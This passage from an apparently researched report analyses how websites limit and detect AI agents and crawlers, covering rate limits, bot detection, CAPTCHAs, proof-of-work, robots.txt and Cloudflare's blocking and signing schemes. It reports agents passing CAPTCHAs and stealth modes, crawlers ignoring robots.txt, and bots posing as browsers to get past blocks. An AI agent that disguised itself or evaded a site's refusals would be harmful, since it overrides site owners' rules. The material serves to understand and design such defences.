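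Akella, Seshan and colleagues, in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, studied senders with one connection each who could change how fast TCP sped up and slowed down. With an older version of TCP called Reno and simple queues that dropped packets only when full, selfish senders still used the network reasonably efficiently. With newer versions that recovered from losses more easily, they used it very inefficiently. A likely explanation is that Reno often stalled after losing several packets at once, which penalised sending too fast. The newer versions removed most of that penalty, which corresponds to a fall in L. They found that a simple remedy based on a method called CHOKe was enough to restore efficiency. In CHOKe, a router compares each new packet with a random one from its queue and drops both if they belong to the same stream. A stream that fills the queue is therefore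 the most likely to lose packets, and the router doesn't need a counter for every sender.

Opening several connections at once gets around limits of this kind. Shenker already regarded this as cheating, even when a program did it only to finish sooner. Zhang, Towsley and Gong (2005), in *TCP Connection Game*, analysed users who have unlimited data to send over one shared link and choose how many connections to open. If their round-trip times are equal, each user's share of the link is the number of their connections divided by the total. A user with nine connections gets half of a link shared with nine users who have one each. Another connection always increases a user's share, so in equilibrium everyone opens as many as the system allows. The link carries no more useful data than before, and a growing part of what users send is lost. Without a limit on connections, this waste can grow without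 bound.

The outcome changes if sending packets reduces a user's payoff. Zhang and colleagues define the payoff as the amount that arrives minus β times the amount sent, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, sending no longer benefits the user once half the packets fail to arrive. With this deduction, the waste is bounded as long as the link can handle one connection per user. The deduction applies to every packet, including lost ones, so a user cannot avoid it by opening more connections.

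Splitting can also cause harm when a router treats every stream equally. In Floyd and Fall's simulations, some streams kept sending packets towards a slow link that had to discard most of them. Serving the streams in turn prevented most of the waste when there was one such stream and three normal ones. With three such streams and one normal one, the shared link delivered only 35 per cent of the useful data it could have carried, though this was better than the 10 per cent it delivered when the router served packets in order of arrival. Floyd and Fall concluded that a very large number of small greedy streams could threaten a heavily congested network regardless of how its routers shared capacity.

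### A charge for excessive orders

Stock exchanges have a similar problem with high-frequency traders, firms whose programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. Every order uses capacity on the exchange's systems and on those of everyone who follows its prices, but the trader usually pays only when an order leads to a trade. On 1 September 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange began charging a fee to traders who sent many more orders than they completed. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) compares trading before and after the change.

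The exchange charged 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each message beyond 70 per completed order, counted over a month. A trader with 1,000 completed orders and 100,000 countable messages would pay 1,500 kroner for the 30,000 messages over the limit. The exchange didn't count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or volume. These exemptions protected market makers, who constantly offer to buy and sell and so make it easier for others to trade. Completed orders worth less than 500 kroner didn't raise the limit, which stopped traders from using tiny purchases to get more free messages.

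When the exchange announced the fee in May 2012, some traders were far above the threshold. The highest ratio that month for one trader in one stock was 944. Jørgensen and colleagues found 64 cases with a ratio above 50 that month. By September, the ratio had fallen by an average of 36 per cent in these cases and risen by an average of 54 per cent in the others. The exchange told the researchers that no trader had yet paid the fee.

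This suggests that the heaviest users adjusted their programs to stay below the threshold, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Unusually high or low ratios tend to move back towards the average even without a fee. The average ratio across the market had also dropped from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012, almost all of which preceded the announcement, and it was 16.7 after the fee took effect. The ratio fell by 11 messages per trade more in the stocks most likely to be affected than in other stocks, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 2016 draft, *Throttling hyperactive robots*, also reported that traders had increased their average order size, but the published paper lists larger orders only as a possible response.

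The fee does not seem to have harmed other traders. Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant widening of the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, in the stocks most likely to be affected, and no sign that traders had moved to other exchanges. Similar charges elsewhere had worse results. Italy charged for more than 100 orders per trade, calculated the ratio daily and made no exceptions for orders that helped the market. Spreads there widened by 15 per cent. In Canada they widened by 9 per cent after the regulator began to charge for orders as well as trades, because market makers withdrew. Jørgensen and colleagues think that Oslo's exemptions explain the difference. If so, a charge on harmful conduct may be less likely to drive away useful participants than a charge on volume alone.

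A ratio also works better than a fixed allowance against an agent that splits its traffic. If a trader divides 100,000 messages and 1,000 completed orders equally between two accounts, each account still has 100 messages per order and the total fee is the same. A website could similarly charge shopping agents for page views beyond a certain number per purchase. It would need an account to bill, and it could not use the method for visitors who never buy anything. Some sites charge crawlers for each page instead.

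### What another identity is worth

A rate limit detects every identity that exceeds the cap, and it rarely affects restrained agents if the cap is generous and colleagues don't share an allowance. An aggressive agent loses little from a simple refusal and more from a lockout, but it can avoid both by using more identities.

Splitting pays when a new identity's extra requests are worth more than the identity costs. On the site in the earlier example, if one more address costs $1 a day and allows 172,800 requests a day, splitting pays once a page is worth about 0.0006 cents. If the site instead requires an account that costs $20, lasts a month and allows 1,000 requests a day, a page must be worth more than a hundred times as much. The site could also discourage splitting by lowering the cap to 500 requests a day, but a restrained agent that needs 1,000 pages a day would then get only half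 of them, while an aggressive one could buy a second account.

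## Bot detection, challenges and traps

If an agent spreads its requests over many IP addresses, a site can count them together only by recognizing the visitor in some other way, such as by its fingerprint or how it moves around a page. Bot-detection services collect such clues, but they mostly use them to tell people from programs, which doesn't distinguish an aggressive agent from a restrained one.

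### From clues to a score

A site can look up whether an IP address belongs to a data centre or a home connection, and whether it has a record of abuse. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, recorded visits from six AI agents and found that 88 per cent of the addresses used by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent belonged to hosting companies. Two other agents, Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use, used home connections on more than thirty networks each, and a reputation service flagged almost none of their addresses. An agent that runs on its user's computer has the user's address.

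A browser and a server use a protocol called TLS to agree on how to encrypt their traffic. The browser first sends an unencrypted list of the encryption methods and options it supports. Different programs send different lists, and a widely used tool called JA4 condenses each list into a short code. In the test, ChatGPT Agent offered 28 encryption methods, more than most tools, and no other tool had the same JA4 code. Agents that control an ordinary copy of Chrome often have the same code as a person using Chrome.

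Each request also carries headers, lines of text that include the user-agent string. Headers are easy to fake, but the site can check whether they are consistent with each other. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that the agent AutoGen sent contradictory information about its browser, and that Browser Use sent combinations of headers that break the rules real browsers follow.

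Once the page has loaded, a script can read the screen size, the installed fonts, the number of processor cores and many other traits. ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 cores, an unusual combination that makes it easy to recognize.

Scripts can also record how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven agents with 56 students. Three of the agents pasted text into forms, and three others typed far faster than any student, with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. When an agent clicked, its pointer jumped straight to the target, while students' pointers moved there continuously.

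A detector combines such clues into a score. As an invented example, suppose one visit in ten comes from software, so the odds that a visitor is a program are 1 to 9. If data-centre addresses are 20 times as common among programs as among people, such an address raises the odds to 20 to 9. If pointer jumps are 10 times as common among programs, they raise the odds again to 200 to 9, a probability of about 96 per cent. Multiplying the figures this way is valid only if the two clues are otherwise unrelated. The site chooses its own thresholds, and might serve visitors who score below 50 per cent, test those between 50 and 95, and block the rest. Lower thresholds stop more programs but also more people.

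### CAPTCHAs and silent checks

A CAPTCHA is a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters. Fayolle and colleagues report that machine learning has made many older designs easy for programs. Some bot operators pay people to solve the rest. Each of these CAPTCHAs costs the operator a small fee, so an aggressive agent loses more than a restrained one only if it has to solve more of them.

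Newer services often check visitors silently. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visitor without showing a puzzle. Cloudflare, which more than a fifth of all websites use for hosting or security, offers a similar service called Turnstile. It examines the browser in the background and presents a challenge if the visit looks suspicious.

### Paying with computation

A proof-of-work challenge makes the visitor's computer solve a puzzle before it can open the page. Anubis, a free program from a developer called Techaro, is a well-known example. The server sends a string of text, and the visitor's browser adds a number to it and computes a hash, a fixed-length value that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The browser tries one number after another until the hash begins with enough zeros. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so getting four zeros takes an average of 16⁴,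 or 65,536, attempts. The server checks the answer with a single calculation, then gives the browser a cookie that lets it in without another puzzle until the cookie expires.

Ormandy (2025) found in *Anubis* that a small virtual machine from Google's free tier could make about two million attempts a second. The table applies that speed to different difficulty levels.

| Zeros required | Average attempts | Time for one puzzle | Time for a million puzzles |
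|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (default) | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds | 8.7 hours |
| 5 | about 1 million | 0.5 seconds | 5.8 days |
| 6 | about 17 million | 8 seconds | 93 days |

The cookie a crawler gets for solving a puzzle lasts seven days by default, so a crawler that keeps it can fetch a million pages for the same 0.03 seconds of work as a person who reads one. Ormandy calculated that the small machine could solve a week's puzzles for 11,508 sites in about six minutes. If the machine costs a cent an hour, a crawler that solves a new puzzle for each of a million pages pays about 9 cents at the default difficulty and $22 at a difficulty of six zeros.

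Making the puzzle harder soon slows the site down for people. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, the home of the Linux operating system's source code, introduced Anubis there with a puzzle that required four zeros. Ryabitsev-Prime later had evidence that bots were solving puzzles that required five, but thought that requiring six would leave the site usable "only to extremely patient people".

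So Anubis requires computing for each new cookie rather than for each page. A site could add a rate limit that lets each cookie fetch only 1,000 pages. Fetching a million pages would then take 1,000 cookies, which require about half a minute of computing at the default difficulty and a little over two hours with six zeros. So little computing would hardly discourage anyone from splitting traffic across cookies.

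Some sites have nevertheless found Anubis useful. GNOME, a free-software project, reported good results before it moved to a commercial bot-management service. Anubis probably helps because many simple scrapers download pages without running the scripts in them, so they can't run the puzzle. If so, it works mainly as a test for a real browser. That would also explain why Techaro warns that it blocks smaller scrapers and may hinder "good bots" such as the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages.

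### The objection from email

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed proof-of-work in 1992 as a remedy for spam. It requires the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer could run a machine for about $1 a day and would want to earn another $1 from it. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per message, as they once had, the machine would have to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in that $2. A puzzle that took 43 seconds per message would limit the machine to about that many.

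Spammers can also hijack other people's computers, which lets them avoid paying for machines or electricity. If they controlled a million machines, reducing spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took almost six minutes per message, limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, so the limit would allow only about four times normal use.

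Laurie and Clayton then examined the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent of them, depending on the limit applied, sent too many messages in a day. But many people switch on their computer shortly before they send email, so they have no time to solve puzzles in advance. Measured hourly, the scheme would have inconvenienced between 5 and 13 per cent of legitimate senders. According to CircleID, Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

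The main reply is that the puzzle need not be equally hard for everyone. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, proposed hard puzzles for new senders and recent spammers, and easy ones for senders with a clean record. A security company had found that more than 95 per cent of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed using existing filters to impose proof-of-work selectively on spam. Both proposals make the work required depend on conduct, and Liu's resembles the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model. Another suggestion was to require a puzzle only for the first message between two people. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the calculation but objected that it would add many complications.

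Liu's scheme relies on detecting a hijacked machine within minutes. A mail provider that can do this could refuse the machine's messages instead. The puzzle would then mainly help wrongly suspected senders, who could solve it to regain a good reputation.

The gap between ordinary and excessive use is much wider on the web than in email. A person might read 50 pages a day, and a crawler might fetch a million. If every page required a puzzle with six zeros, the reader would wait almost seven minutes a day, while the crawler would need 93 days of computing, which would cost only about $22. That sum matters even less to an operator who also pays for a language model to interpret each page. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that the cost of running such agents, which use advanced models and full browsers, currently restricts large-scale use to well-resourced operators.

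### Decoy pages

When Cloudflare's detectors classify a visitor as a bot, its AI Labyrinth tool wastes the bot's time with AI-generated decoy pages instead of blocking it. The more links a crawler follows, the more bandwidth and processing power it uses, and it may fill its collection with useless text. An agent looking for a single answer fails to get it but loses little else.

A trap such as AI Labyrinth is only as accurate as the detector that triggers it. If the detector mistakes a restrained agent for an aggressive one, the agent receives no error message, so it may pass false information to its principal without either of them noticing. Fayolle and colleagues did not test AI Labyrinth because it isn't meant to block visitors, so their results don't show how much it hinders a crawler.

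A site could instead set a trap for bots that break its rules. It might place a link that human readers can't see in a section that its rules close to bots. In principle, only a bot that ignores the rules would follow the link. The rules would have to be clear, because some agents read a page's underlying code and, as Kang and colleagues point out, may encounter content that a person wouldn't see.

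### Twelve tools and nine protected sites

From January to May 2026, Fayolle and colleagues ran ten test sites. Seven had one type of defence, two had a combination and one had none. The researchers sent twelve tools to the sites: three simple download programs, three programs that control a browser by script, and six agents built on language models. To succeed, a tool had to submit a short form that included a code from the live page. The researchers started 1,449 visits in January and February and analysed 1,383 of them.

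Combining the six agents with different models and settings gave 16 set-ups. The table shows how many tools or set-ups got through each defence. Two agent set-ups timed out and are counted as failures.

| Defence | Download programs (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | Agent set-ups (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| User-agent filter | 2 | 3 | 16 |
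| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Anubis | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot and AI-bot blocking | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare blocking | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Two versions of the open-source agent OpenClaw passed every test, as did Anthropic's Claude for Chrome with the Sonnet 4.5 model. With Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome found the right place to click on the Prosopo CAPTCHA but failed to click it. More recent models may well do better.

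Cloudflare's blocking is probably more effective against many real bots than the table shows. The download programs ran from a university network, whose addresses have a good reputation, and the researchers found that the tool they installed blocked only traffic from known data centres. They also tested only free or default versions of the defences.

In a small test of persistence, the researchers reran agents that a defence had stopped, this time with instructions to change their behaviour if blocked. This did not improve the overall success rate. Success seems to have depended more on the agent's software and model than on its persistence, although the test did not cover more demanding forms of persistence, such as opening new accounts.

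Stealth settings, which are meant to make an agent look less like software, often made it more likely to fail bot checks. Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile with ordinary settings but failed both in stealth mode, although stealth mode did get it past Cloudflare's blocking. Some of the changes that stealth mode made to the browser's traits contradicted each other. Browser Use's ordinary cloud version passed reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's blocking, but its stealth mode failed both. The stealth mode's visits came almost entirely from data-centre addresses with a poor reputation.

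The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the tools from one another and from people, leaving out the download programs. Its accuracy was 60 per cent with addresses alone, 45 per cent with TLS codes alone, 93 per cent with browser traits alone and 99.3 per cent with all three. Every tool included was therefore recognizable, even those that had passed every defence.

These findings are compatible because the classifier had an easier task than the defences. It learned from labelled visits by the same tools it later had to identify, whereas a commercial service has to judge unfamiliar visitors without blocking too many people. A CAPTCHA doesn't identify the software, so a recognizable agent can still solve it. Stealth settings fail because they change some of the browser's traits and create combinations that real browsers rarely have, whereas an agent in its user's normal browser has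 mostly consistent traits.

A site could add the classifier's findings to its defences, but how well the classifier works on the public is unknown, because the human visits came from the researchers, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux laptops. Even a small error rate matters on a busy site. If a site has 100,000 human visits and 1,000 agent visits a day, a detector that catches every agent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human visits will flag 1,000 of each.

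### Recognizing a particular agent

Three other studies from 2026 try to identify which agent or model is behind a visit. They mostly report an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found.

Wang and colleagues had seven agents book a flight, shop and write in a forum on a test site, a thousand times each in total. Browser traits alone gave an F1 score of 0.82 for telling the agents from students. Typing, scrolling and pointer movements gave 0.999. All the clues together gave a perfect score, and with them the classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance.

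The classifier scored lower on tasks it had not seen in training. With behaviour alone, its scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.80, but adding browser traits brought them back to between 0.93 and 0.97. It could also identify only these seven agents. Wang and colleagues expect agents to become more human-like, which would weaken many of the clues.

Kang and colleagues combined request timing, TLS and header data, and behaviour on the page. They identified six agents, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100 per cent accuracy on their own test site. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude agents had almost identical network traits but used the mouse and keyboard differently. In a live test, where a site has to decide before it has all the data, the F1 score after three requests was only a little over 0.6.

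In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the language model rather than the product. They gave 14 models the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser, and recorded their clicks, scrolling and timing on Wikipedia and Amazon. F1 scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another, but training on both raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. Random delays between actions made the original classifier less accurate, but retraining it on visits with these delays largely restored its accuracy.

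The method was much weaker at detecting that a model was new to it. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.6 for most models but below 0.5 for some. Lugoloobi and colleagues are mainly concerned that a hostile site could identify a model and choose an attack known to work on it. Restrained agents face this risk too.

### Automation and aggression

Pasted text, pointer jumps and an odd number of processor cores are signs of automation, but they don't show how many people an agent writes to or whether it accepts a refusal. If the two agents looking for dentists run on the same software, they will have much the same fingerprint. A site that blocks agents on this basis penalizes both equally often, and in the payoff model such a penalty never makes restraint the better strategy. The studies can't show whether detection affects aggressive agents more, because nearly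 all their agents did modest errands, such as booking one flight or filling in one form.

Bot detection could even be worse for restrained agents than a defence that treats all agents equally. When Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free bot controls, only one of their seven agents, Manus, failed to complete its tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare probably recognized it because it identified itself. Suppose a site blocks half of the agents that identify themselves but only a tenth of those that don't, and a blocked agent loses only what it would have gained. If the restrained agent identifies itself and the aggressive one doesn't, their average gains fall from 6 and 10 to 3 and 9, which increases the aggressive agent's advantage from 4 to 6.

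Fingerprints are more useful when a site combines them with evidence of behaviour. If an agent sends one request a second from each of fifty addresses and all the connections have the same rare fingerprint, the site can count them together as fifty requests a second. But many customers of one cloud agent may share a fingerprint. If thirty of them each send a request every ten seconds, together they exceed a limit of two a second, although none of them is sending requests at an excessive rate. For widely shared fingerprints, the site therefore needs a higher limit or another identifier, such as an account.

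Repeated attempts after a refusal are another sign of aggression, because they show persistence directly. Fayolle and colleagues found that when Turnstile left ChatGPT Agent waiting indefinitely, the agent sometimes gave up and sometimes looked for another way in. A site that can link an agent's attempts could treat these two behaviours differently. It would have to allow for people who fail a CAPTCHA several times, and for programs that retry after a temporary fault at the intervals the site specifies.

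Disguise is a more ambiguous sign of aggression. An agent that gives false information about its browser may be hiding from a ban, and contradictory traits can expose it. But some tools change their traits by default. Skyvern reported the same screen size and time zone on every computer Wang and colleagues ran it on, and its user may never have asked for that. A restrained agent may also hide what it is because the site blocks all AI software, and an aggressive crawler may overload a server under its real name. People also alter their own browsers, with plugins such as JShelter. Anubis's challenge page, quoted in a FreeBSD forum thread called *What bizarre idiocy has lead to Anubus gatekeeping access to the Wiki?*, includes a request to switch off such plugins because they disable features the puzzle needs.

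There is little evidence on how often these defences stop people. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, the human visitors were the researchers themselves, and they passed every defence. The best classifier by Wang and colleagues made no mistakes on a test set with about 109 human visits, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to nearly 3 per cent, and all of the visitors were students at one university. Ormandy describes losing access to kernel.org because he wasn't using a desktop browser, and points to many complaints from Anubis users with slow devices, but complaints don't show how common these problems are.

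Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fayolle and colleagues report results for people who use screen readers, voice control or other assistive tools. Someone who navigates by keyboard may produce no pointer movement, and someone who uses dictation software may enter a whole sentence at once. Both could resemble an agent in the traits that best separated agents from students.

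## Crawler rules, default blocking and verified access

A site needs less bot detection when automated visitors identify themselves. Many crawlers put their real name in the user-agent string, and sites have published rules for them for thirty years, but compliance was voluntary. Since 2024, Cloudflare has offered to block AI crawlers for customers who don't want them. It also gives verified status to crawlers and agents that prove their identity, and it can revoke that status.

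### A rule without a penalty

Websites publish their rules for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. The file lists crawlers by user-agent string and specifies which parts of the site each may or may not fetch. It can also set a crawl delay, a minimum wait between requests. The server doesn't enforce these rules, so they work only if a crawler fetches the file, finds the lines that apply to it and obeys them.

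In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured how many crawlers obey robots.txt. They recorded 40 days of traffic to 36 sites at their university and found 130 bots that gave a known name. On one site with heavy bot traffic, they replaced the usual robots.txt file with three stricter versions for two weeks each. The first required 30 seconds between requests, the second allowed access to only one section of the site, and the third disallowed every page. The second and third versions exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines.

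For the file that sets a delay, compliance is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two files, it is the share of requests that went to permitted pages. Reading robots.txt itself is always permitted.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section open | All pages closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| Crawlers collecting AI training data | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
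| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Crawlers for search-engine marketing | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Browsers running without a screen | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average of all types, including others | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. The averages fit this, but AI assistants and training crawlers complied best with the total ban. The figures for AI assistants describe a single bot, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody using ChatGPT needs them. While the ban was in force, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot fetched nothing except the rules file, robots.txt. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, complied in under 3 per cent of its requests, and ByteDance makes no promise to respect robots.txt. Apple does promise this, but its Applebot complied in only 4 per cent.

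The high scores for the crawl delay overstate its effect, because many bots were already that slow. Of the 27 bots for which Kim and colleagues report a statistical test, only six kept to the delay significantly more often than before. The scores for the total ban may be too low, because the analysis leaves out bots with fewer than five visits under any of the files, which could exclude a crawler that read the ban and stayed away.

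Fifteen of 47 bots did not fetch the rules file during the two weeks of the total ban. Across other sites with restrictions, fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked the file at least once a week, so a site that tightens its rules may wait a long time for an effect.

Other bots use a false name. For 18 well-known bots, Kim and colleagues found a few visits under the bot's name that came from unexpected networks, including 33 of the 9,103 visits with Googlebot's name. The university had already filtered out some impostors, so the number of attempts was probably higher. A crawler that poses as an ordinary browser does not appear among the named bots.

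The best-known accusation of this kind is against Perplexity, an AI search engine company. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that it had set up new websites, disallowed all bots in robots.txt and then asked Perplexity's engine about the sites, and that the answers included details of their content. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests kept coming from software posing as Chrome, at addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's browser traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that an assistant that fetches a page in response to a user's question isn't a crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it benefits from such findings. Measuring traffic can't settle Perplexity's second argument, which is about which rules apply to agents.

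In the payoff model, an unenforced rule lowers only the restrained agent's gain. If a site's rules close half the pages that a task needs, the restrained agent's gain might fall from 6 to 3, while an aggressive agent still gains 10. On its own, robots.txt therefore increases the advantage of aggression. But it also makes violations easy to recognize, so a site can penalize them. If a bot reads the file and then fetches a closed page, its operator can hardly claim not to have known the rules.

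### From a request to a block

Cloudflare can enforce a site's preferences because visitors' requests pass through its network first. In July 2024, it gave customers a free one-click switch to block AI crawlers. Fortune (2024) reported that the switch was useful but imprecise. Some sites wanted to admit particular crawlers under licensing agreements, or hoped that chatbots would cite them. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots*, the switch covered verified crawlers that collect training data and some unverified bots that behaved similarly.

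In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites, a change it presented as giving power back to content creators. It also offered to write customers' robots.txt files. By September, more than 3.8 million domains were using this service to refuse AI training, according to Cloudflare (2025).

In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced a finer division of bots into search, agent and training classes. (Bryan Becker is a product director at Cloudflare, not the economist whose model of punishment appears above.) Search bots collect pages to answer questions about them later. Agent bots act for a person, usually in real time, and include ChatGPT-User and agents that control a browser. Training bots collect material for building models. Site owners can set a separate policy for each class, and a bot with several purposes belongs to several classes.

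Under the July plan, from 15 September Cloudflare would block Training and Agent bots on new customers' pages with advertisements but continue to allow Search bots. Lee and Becker argue that an advertisement shows the owner wants a person to see the page. When an agent reads the page for its user, the user doesn't see it, whereas a search engine sends visitors.

Each of the three classes covers a whole category, so a site that blocks the Agent class stops both agents looking for dentists, provided both declare themselves.

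### The exception for the largest search engines

Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot collect pages for both search and AI training. Under the July plan, a site that blocked Training would also have blocked all three. The newsletter article *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* pointed out that this rewarded companies such as OpenAI, which run separate crawlers for the two purposes, and punished Google, Apple and Microsoft.

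It would also have harmed the sites. *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a summary of a Cloudflare post, reports that in June 2025 Google's crawlers fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Sites therefore received far more visitors per page crawled from Google than from the other two. This is consistent with Cloudflare's report that 17 per cent of site owners restrict AI training but fewer than 1 per cent block search crawlers.

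The change that took effect on 15 September was milder. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* explains that Cloudflare added a setting called Disallow AI Training and moved sites that had been blocking training to it. The setting disallows training in robots.txt and blocks crawlers that only collect training data. It lets mixed crawlers crawl for search if Cloudflare has labelled them "Accountable". A site can still choose Block, which now stops Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot completely.

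To earn the label, an operator must meet four requirements or commit to a date for meeting them:

- Site owners can opt out of AI training through robots.txt or something similar.
- They can opt out of AI-generated search summaries.
- They can see, page by page, how the operator uses their content.
- The operator publicly confirms that opting out of training won't affect a site's ranking in ordinary search results.

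Cloudflare accepted Apple, Google and Microsoft based on existing features and promises with deadlines. Microsoft's support for the refusal in robots.txt isn't due until early 2027. Until then, a site has to use a different tag, which also removes its links from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

The threat may have led to some concessions, such as the page-by-page reports that Google and Apple are preparing. But Google already offered an opt-out from training, and the companies got easier terms than those in the July plan because sites depend on them. Mixed crawlers make up 36.6 per cent of verified crawler traffic on Cloudflare's network. A small search engine with the same kind of crawler and no agreement with Cloudflare remains blocked wherever a site refuses training, even though it may crawl far less than Google or Apple does.

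Cloudflare kept its July plan for agents on new sites with advertising, and it recommends that sites without advertising allow all three classes. When it moved customers from the old one-click block to the new settings, it also blocked agents on their pages with advertisements. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* notes that this affects tools consumers use to compare products, and that sites can block agents but have no directive for asking them to stay away.

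### Has blocking changed what crawlers do?

The clearest before-and-after figure is for Bytespider, whose traffic fell by 71.45 per cent in a year, after the one-click block went live and more than a million customers had switched it on, according to the same summary of Cloudflare's figures. Kim and colleagues found that Bytespider largely ignored robots.txt in early 2025, so the block may have stopped crawling that robots.txt could not.

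However, the figure has no comparison group and counts only requests made under the name Bytespider. ByteDance may have needed fewer pages, or it may have moved its crawling to software with another name. Traffic from AI training crawlers as a whole rose by 65 per cent in the six months before June 2025, so even if the block restrained one crawler, it did not restrain all of them.

### Charging for pages

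Along with the default block of July 2025, Cloudflare opened a marketplace called Pay Per Crawl. A site could set a price, and a declared crawler that requested a page received the status code 402, "Payment Required", and could pay or leave. Charging per page makes large-scale crawling expensive. If the price were a tenth of a cent per page, an agent that read 50 pages would pay five cents, while a crawler that read a million would pay $1,000. The computing needed to solve a million of Anubis's hard puzzles costs about $22.

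The charge applies only to crawlers that declare themselves or that Cloudflare detects, so it penalises high-volume crawling only if detection is good.

In July 2026, Cloudflare turned the scheme into Pay Per Use. The Next Web (2026) reports that publishers are now paid when their content shapes an AI answer, not just when a crawler fetches it, and that the first partners were the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. This may pay publishers more fairly, but a fee based on answers gives a crawler less reason to limit its requests than a fee for each page.

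### How a signed request works

Since a user-agent string proves nothing, Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare announced in May 2025, adds a cryptographic signature to each request.

The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own domain. Before an agent sends a request, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from certain parts of the request, including the name of the site and an expiry time. The request carries the signature, a list of the signed parts and a pointer to the operator's public key. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. Nobody can produce a matching signature without the private key. A signature copied from a request to one site fails at another, and it soon expires.

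A valid signature proves that the request comes from whoever controls the key. It contains no information about whether the agent behaves well.

*The age of agents* (Lee, August 2025) introduced a class of "signed agents" for software that ordinary users direct. To qualify, an agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy, and the company that runs its browser must sign its requests. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own cloud browser also signs its requests, and Cloudflare's detector always scores it 1, meaning certainly automated. A signature therefore makes an agent as easy to block as to admit.

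Verified status requires more than a signature, because the operator must also represent itself honestly and not abuse its access. A site can publish which of three levels of use it allows: no storage or reuse, indexing and short excerpts with a link, or full summaries and reproduction. Lee and Becker say a bot that abuses these signals will lose its Verified status, and bots that reproduce content in full can't have it. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026) adds that Cloudflare will tell its larger customers whether Verified bots comply.

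Until July 2026, Cloudflare's basic protection allowed every Verified bot by default. Now a Verified bot gets in only if the site's policy allows its class of bot. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default.

### How strong is the deterrent?

Lee and Becker describe losing trusted status across more than 20 per cent of web domains as "a deterrent with teeth". They give no figures on how many operators have lost it or what those operators did afterwards, but the four quantities in the payoff model indicate roughly which operators it should deter.

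Cloudflare sees every request that a Verified crawler sends to its customers, so it should usually detect a crawler that floods a server or fetches closed pages. It can probably seldom detect a company that breaks its promises about how it will use the content. A company might collect pages for a search index and then train a model on them, and its requests would look the same as if it had only built the index.

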